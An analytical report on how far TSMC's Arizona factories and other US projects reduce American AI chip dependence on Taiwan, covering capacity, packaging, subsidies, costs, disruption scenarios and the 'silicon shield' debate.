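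TSMC has set no deadline for spending the $265 billion. When analysts asked for one in July, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had a plan but no firm schedule, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC expected to invest $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026, so $265 billion is more than four years of its total investment at that rate. The number of factories is also unclear. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* counts ten logic factories and two packaging plants, but Wei said the four or more plants he added in July would include packaging, so there may be fewer than ten logic factories.

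| Site | Operating in December 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix | One factory, making 4-nanometre chips since late 2024 | 3 nm from the third quarter of 2027, 2 nm by the end of the decade, packaging reportedly by 2028 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A process, mostly for Intel's own processors | Chips for outside customers |
| Intel, New Mexico | Advanced packaging | More work for outside customers |
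| Samsung, Texas | No frontier AI chips | 2 nm, with Tesla as first major customer |
| Micron, Idaho and New York | No HBM | Memory dies from about 2027 in Idaho and 2030 in New York |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | No HBM | HBM stacking from about 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | No packaging yet | Packaging from about 2028, second phase complete by the end of 2029 |

The Phoenix factory's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC says only that the campus will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, but its original plan for the first factory was 20,000. At that rate, Phoenix could in theory have made more than half of the advanced wafers used for the four big designers' AI chips in 2025, which was about 34,000 a month worldwide.

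Apple takes a large part of the Phoenix factory's output. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple is getting more than 100 million chips from Phoenix in 2026. If those chips average one square centimetre and each wafer yields about 600 good ones, Apple uses roughly 14,000 of the planned 20,000 wafers a month. Even if AI chip designers got the other 6,000, these would cover less than a fifth of what AI chips used in 2025, and the designers need more wafers now. This is a rough guess, since the factory may have outgrown its original plan.

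TSMC started making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2022 and will start in Phoenix nearly five years later. It puts its newest process in factories in Taiwan because the engineers there have to work closely with its research teams, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The lag matters less for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chip designers have tended to use processes that are a few years old.

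Intel is the only American company with a comparable process. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel signed the customer, which is unnamed, in November for 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. But Intel's finance chief said in March that the number of working chips still varied a lot from wafer to wafer, according to *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (Tom's Hardware). Intel also cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

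Samsung planned to open its Texas site in 2024 but later delayed the opening to 2026. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, puts the cost of Samsung's two factories there at about $45 billion. Jacobs expects the American projects under way to raise the country's chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030, which would still be only about a tenth of world output. Those figures cover all kinds of chips.

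### The subsidies and the Intel stake

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 with about $52 billion for the chip industry, $39 billion of it to help companies build factories. The largest grants went to Intel (up to $7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). TSMC can also borrow up to $5 billion. The government pays the grants in stages as companies reach agreed milestones.

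The tax credit is now worth much more to TSMC than the grant. The Act let companies deduct 25 percent of their spending on chip factories from their taxes, and Congress raised this to 35 percent in 2025. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* puts the cost of a 2-nanometre factory at $25 billion to $35 billion. If all the spending on a $30 billion factory qualified, the credit would be $10.5 billion. The credit covers only factories whose construction begins by the end of 2026, the deadline set in the original Act. That deadline may help explain a groundbreaking in December.

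In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10 percent of Intel in exchange for $5.7 billion in grants not yet paid and $3.2 billion awarded for military chips. The government has no board seat and generally votes with the board. It can buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which discourages Intel from selling the business.

The deal brought Intel little money that the government hadn't already promised, and it dropped most of the construction milestones attached to the grants. That looks like a step backwards for getting factories built. The government's help in finding customers may matter more. The Daily Upside's *Brightening Prospects for Intel's Foundry Drive Stock Gains* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's $5 billion investment, a preliminary deal with Apple and a joint project with Elon Musk's companies all followed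 meetings at which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged executives to work with Intel. Intel's foundry business still lost $2.4 billion on sales of $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

### Following one Arizona-made processor

Even when a Blackwell's two processor dies are made in Phoenix, the blank wafers probably come from Japan or from a Japanese company's plant elsewhere, though GlobalWafers of Taiwan opened a factory in Texas in 2025. The photoresist is mostly Japanese. ASML assembles the EUV machines in the Netherlands but makes their light sources in San Diego, and much of the other equipment is American.

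TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona. They run a process that colleagues in Taiwan developed, and many of them trained there or came from there. If the Arizona plant lost contact with Taiwan, it could presumably keep using its existing recipes, but it would have more trouble fixing unexplained drops in yield or introducing a new process.

The finished wafers then go abroad for packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026 TSMC still packaged every Arizona-made Blackwell die in Taiwan. There TSMC joins the dies to HBM, mostly from South Korea, on a substrate that contains Japanese insulating film. The chip returns to North America either already in a server or to be installed in one. Judged by whether one missing stage can stop a delivery, it is as foreign-made as a Blackwell whose wafer was made in Taiwan.

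Companies are working hardest to close the gap in packaging. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. In June it signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing from Amkor's Arizona campus, according to TSMC and Amkor. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia then promised Amkor a $1.5 billion prepayment to expand there. In September Amkor raised its planned investment to about $12 billion. But a packaging plant in Arizona wouldn't help much if TSMC continued to place dies on interposers only in Taiwan.

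Intel offers the most promising shortcut, because it already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. Its method, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. Microsoft signed up to use it in November, and Google has reportedly been designing a chip around it. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he welcomed the alternative. EMIB could in principle combine dies made in Phoenix with HBM without sending them to Taiwan, but designers have to plan for it from the start, so existing Blackwell designs couldn't switch to it in a crisis.

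Moving memory production to the United States will take longer. SK Hynix's Indiana plant would stack dies made in South Korea, so the harder step, making the dies, would stay there. Micron's Idaho factory could eventually supply American-made dies, and Micron has said it will package HBM in the United States too. But Micron had less than a fifth of the HBM market in mid-2026 and couldn't replace SK Hynix and Samsung quickly.

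### Which interruptions the factory protects against

| Interruption | Does Phoenix help now? | With packaging plants open? |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake that stops TSMC's logic factories but spares its packaging | Yes | Yes |
| Blockade of Taiwan | No, the dies can't be packaged | Partly, while memory still arrives from South Korea |
| South Korean limit on HBM | No | No |
| Dutch halt to ASML parts and servicing | No | No |
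| Flaw in a process that all TSMC's factories use | No | No |
| American tariff on finished chips | No, the chip returns as an import | Yes, if the final chip is made at home |

The Phoenix factory would help most after an earthquake in Taiwan, one of the more likely interruptions, and least in a blockade, which politicians usually give as the reason for building it. In a blockade today, the factory could keep making Blackwell dies but would have nowhere to send them for packaging.

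Suppose a complete American supply chain did exist. If planned computing capacity grows by a factor g in a year, and a share s of the planned deliveries continues after a blockade begins, the plan exceeds the actual base by a factor of

g ÷ (1 + s(g − 1))

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a total halt in chip deliveries would leave the world's AI computing capacity after one year smaller by a factor of 2.5 than it would otherwise have been. If 30 percent of deliveries continued, the factor would be 1.7. That is a real improvement, and American developers would do even better if they got all the American output, but they would still depend heavily on foreign-made chips.

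Thirty percent is a generous estimate of the American share of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reported in March that factories outside Taiwan might have about 20 percent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and that American ones might have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below by 2030. The City of Phoenix gives the same 30 percent for the completed campus, even though TSMC had by then added another $100 billion to its investment. The city may have repeated an old number, or the share may not have moved because capacity in Taiwan is growing just as fast, since TSMC is building 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging there.

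### How much more it costs and how long it takes

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States vary widely because they measure different things. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group estimated that building and running an American factory for ten years cost about 30 percent more than in Taiwan or South Korea, and attributed much of the gap to foreign subsidies. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights put the extra cost of processing a wafer in Arizona at under 10 percent. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said the same year that her company paid 5 to 20 percent more for chips made there.

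TSMC expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*. Two points of its expected sales is about $3.5 billion. That figure includes factories in Japan and the cost of starting up new plants, so it overstates the extra cost of operating in Arizona. TrendForce reports that the first Phoenix factory was already profitable in 2025.

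Even the high estimates of the added cost of domestic production hardly matter for AI chips. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan and yields enough good dies for 20 Blackwells. The silicon then costs $1,000 per chip, and a 20 percent premium adds $200 to a product that sells for $30,000 or more. Nvidia can ignore that increase, although a maker of cheap phones would care about a 20 percent premium.

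The main drawback of building factories at home is the time it takes. TSMC began building its first Phoenix factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. The second was under construction in December 2022, when TSMC (2022) promised 3-nanometre chips from it in 2026. The company later delayed that to 2028, then moved it forward again. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027, which is ahead of the 2028 date but about a year later than first promised. The building was finished in 2025, so a completed building is a poor sign that production will start soon.

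Hartware reports that TSMC has cut the time for building a factory abroad from about six quarters to four or five. The shorter time must cover only part of the job, because TSMC broke ground on its third factory in April 2025 and plans to move in equipment in September 2027, almost ten quarters later (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). If the fifth factory takes as long as the first two, it will start producing in 2030 or 2031.

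### Stockpiles, allies and a second foundry

Stockpiling finished AI chips makes little sense for a developer that has the buildings and electricity to run them. A developer that buys 100,000 chips a quarter at $40,000 each would need to keep $4 billion of hardware in a warehouse to hold three months' supply in reserve, and that hardware would lose value as faster chips came out. If the developer installed the chips instead, they would do useful work now and would still be working during a blockade.

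Stocks of other things are more useful. Spare power supplies, pumps and network parts would keep servers running, and a packaging plant outside Taiwan could hold unassembled dies and HBM. TSMC keeps safety stocks of helium and hydrogen. The most valuable reserve for AI might be coal and natural gas in Taiwan. More fuel would keep the electricity on for longer in a blockade, though the factories would still need a way to get their chips out.

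Spreading production among allies has some advantages over concentrating it in Arizona. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second factory in Japan from 2028. Japan has experienced engineers and most of the materials suppliers, and its factories would survive an earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade that stayed limited. In a larger war, Chinese missiles could hit them. Each new country also adds a government that can restrict exports, although American developers have for years depended on a foreign government for HBM without much trouble.

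A second foundry for the same design would protect against a problem at TSMC itself, which a TSMC factory in another country can't do. Wei says it takes about five years to choose a technology, test it, prepare capacity and reach high volume, and that customers can't easily switch foundries. He has an interest in customers believing this, but Samsung's and Intel's difficulties suggest he is roughly right.

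Two foundries can make the same processor, at least for smaller chips. Tesla said in 2025 that both TSMC and Samsung would make its AI5 processor, in slightly different physical versions. Redesigning a frontier chip for a second foundry might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which Nvidia could easily afford. Nvidia would then have to give that foundry regular orders, probably at worse yields, because a factory that has never made the chip is no use in an emergency. Shortages may persuade designers to use a second foundry even though security concerns haven't. The Daily Upside cites reports that TSMC's advanced capacity is almost fully booked through 2028 and that AMD and Google have approached Samsung.

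### Does dependence protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan believe the world's need for its chips protects the island, an idea known as the "silicon shield". On this view, China won't attack because it would lose the chips too, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it can't do without them. If this is right, moving factories to Arizona could make a war more likely.

The shield has a strong economic basis. China's electronics industry uses huge numbers of Taiwanese chips, many of them in products it assembles for export. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that losing Taiwan's chip production would be an "economic apocalypse". Some Taiwanese want to use this dependence more openly. Realtid's *Taiwans plan*, a Swedish summary of an article in The Economist, describes a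 debate in Taiwan about how a blockade would stop chip exports because the government would have to give hospitals electricity first. That amounts to a warning to Washington that the United States would lose its AI industry if it didn't intervene in a blockade.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, defend a different version, in which the amount of trade between two countries matters less for deterrence than whether the goods pass through a point that nobody can replace. Unlike a captured oil field, TSMC's factories would soon stop producing for an invader, because they need parts and servicing from ASML and materials from Japan. Pham and Scholten therefore see the whole network behind TSMC as the deterrent, though they concede that it shares some of the weaknesses of economic ties in general.

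Sceptics answer that Beijing's claim to Taiwan has nothing to do with chips. China shelled Taiwanese-held islands in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders treat unification as a matter of national sovereignty. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite the damage to its own trade. Pham and Scholten reply that Russia could redirect its oil and gas, while China has no other source of advanced chips. But American export controls already deny China most of the best ones, which reduces what it would lose by attacking Taiwan. Washington has therefore been weakening this part of the shield since 2022.

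Other critics think the chips make Taiwan a target. If American AI depends on the island, China could use a blockade to hurt the United States in the competition that both governments care about most. "Broken Nest," a well-known 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, which assumes that China wants them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable anyway. That is a good reply to the idea that China would attack to capture them, but China might be content to stop anyone else from using them.

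The claim about American support is just as uncertain. The United States committed by law to selling Taiwan defensive weapons in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, so the relationship doesn't depend on chips. President Trump has accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip industry and has been ambiguous about defending it. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that the shield could work too well from Taiwan's point of view. Lutnick reversed the shield argument in 2025, saying that the United States can't protect Taiwan if the chips it needs for the fight are all made there.

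The available evidence doesn't show whether Taiwan's chip industry deters China from invading. China hasn't invaded since Taiwan began making advanced chips, but it didn't invade before then either. In 2026, American intelligence agencies publicly assessed that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline, which is consistent with either answer. Taiwan's government doesn't seem to rely on chips alone. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) says it is also counting on military technology, including drone swarms.

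Moving chip production from Taiwan to the United States would hardly change China's losses from a war, because the United States wouldn't sell it Arizona-made chips during one. The move would reduce American losses, so it mainly weakens the claim about American support. It should matter less on Pham and Scholten's view, since a TSMC factory in Phoenix uses the same Dutch machines and Japanese materials as one in Taiwan, and China controls neither. If the sceptics are right that chips don't influence Beijing, Taiwan loses jobs and bargaining power but no protection from attack. If the chips make Taiwan a target, moving production makes it somewhat safer.

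The slow pace of construction makes the dispute somewhat less urgent. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Taiwan's silicon shield to stay strong until the end of the decade, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, a repost of a CNBC article. Even with 30 percent of the most advanced production in Arizona, a long blockade of Taiwan would do enormous damage to American AI developers. A president deciding in 2030 whether to help Taiwan would have slightly more freedom to refuse, but the United States would still need Taiwan's chips.
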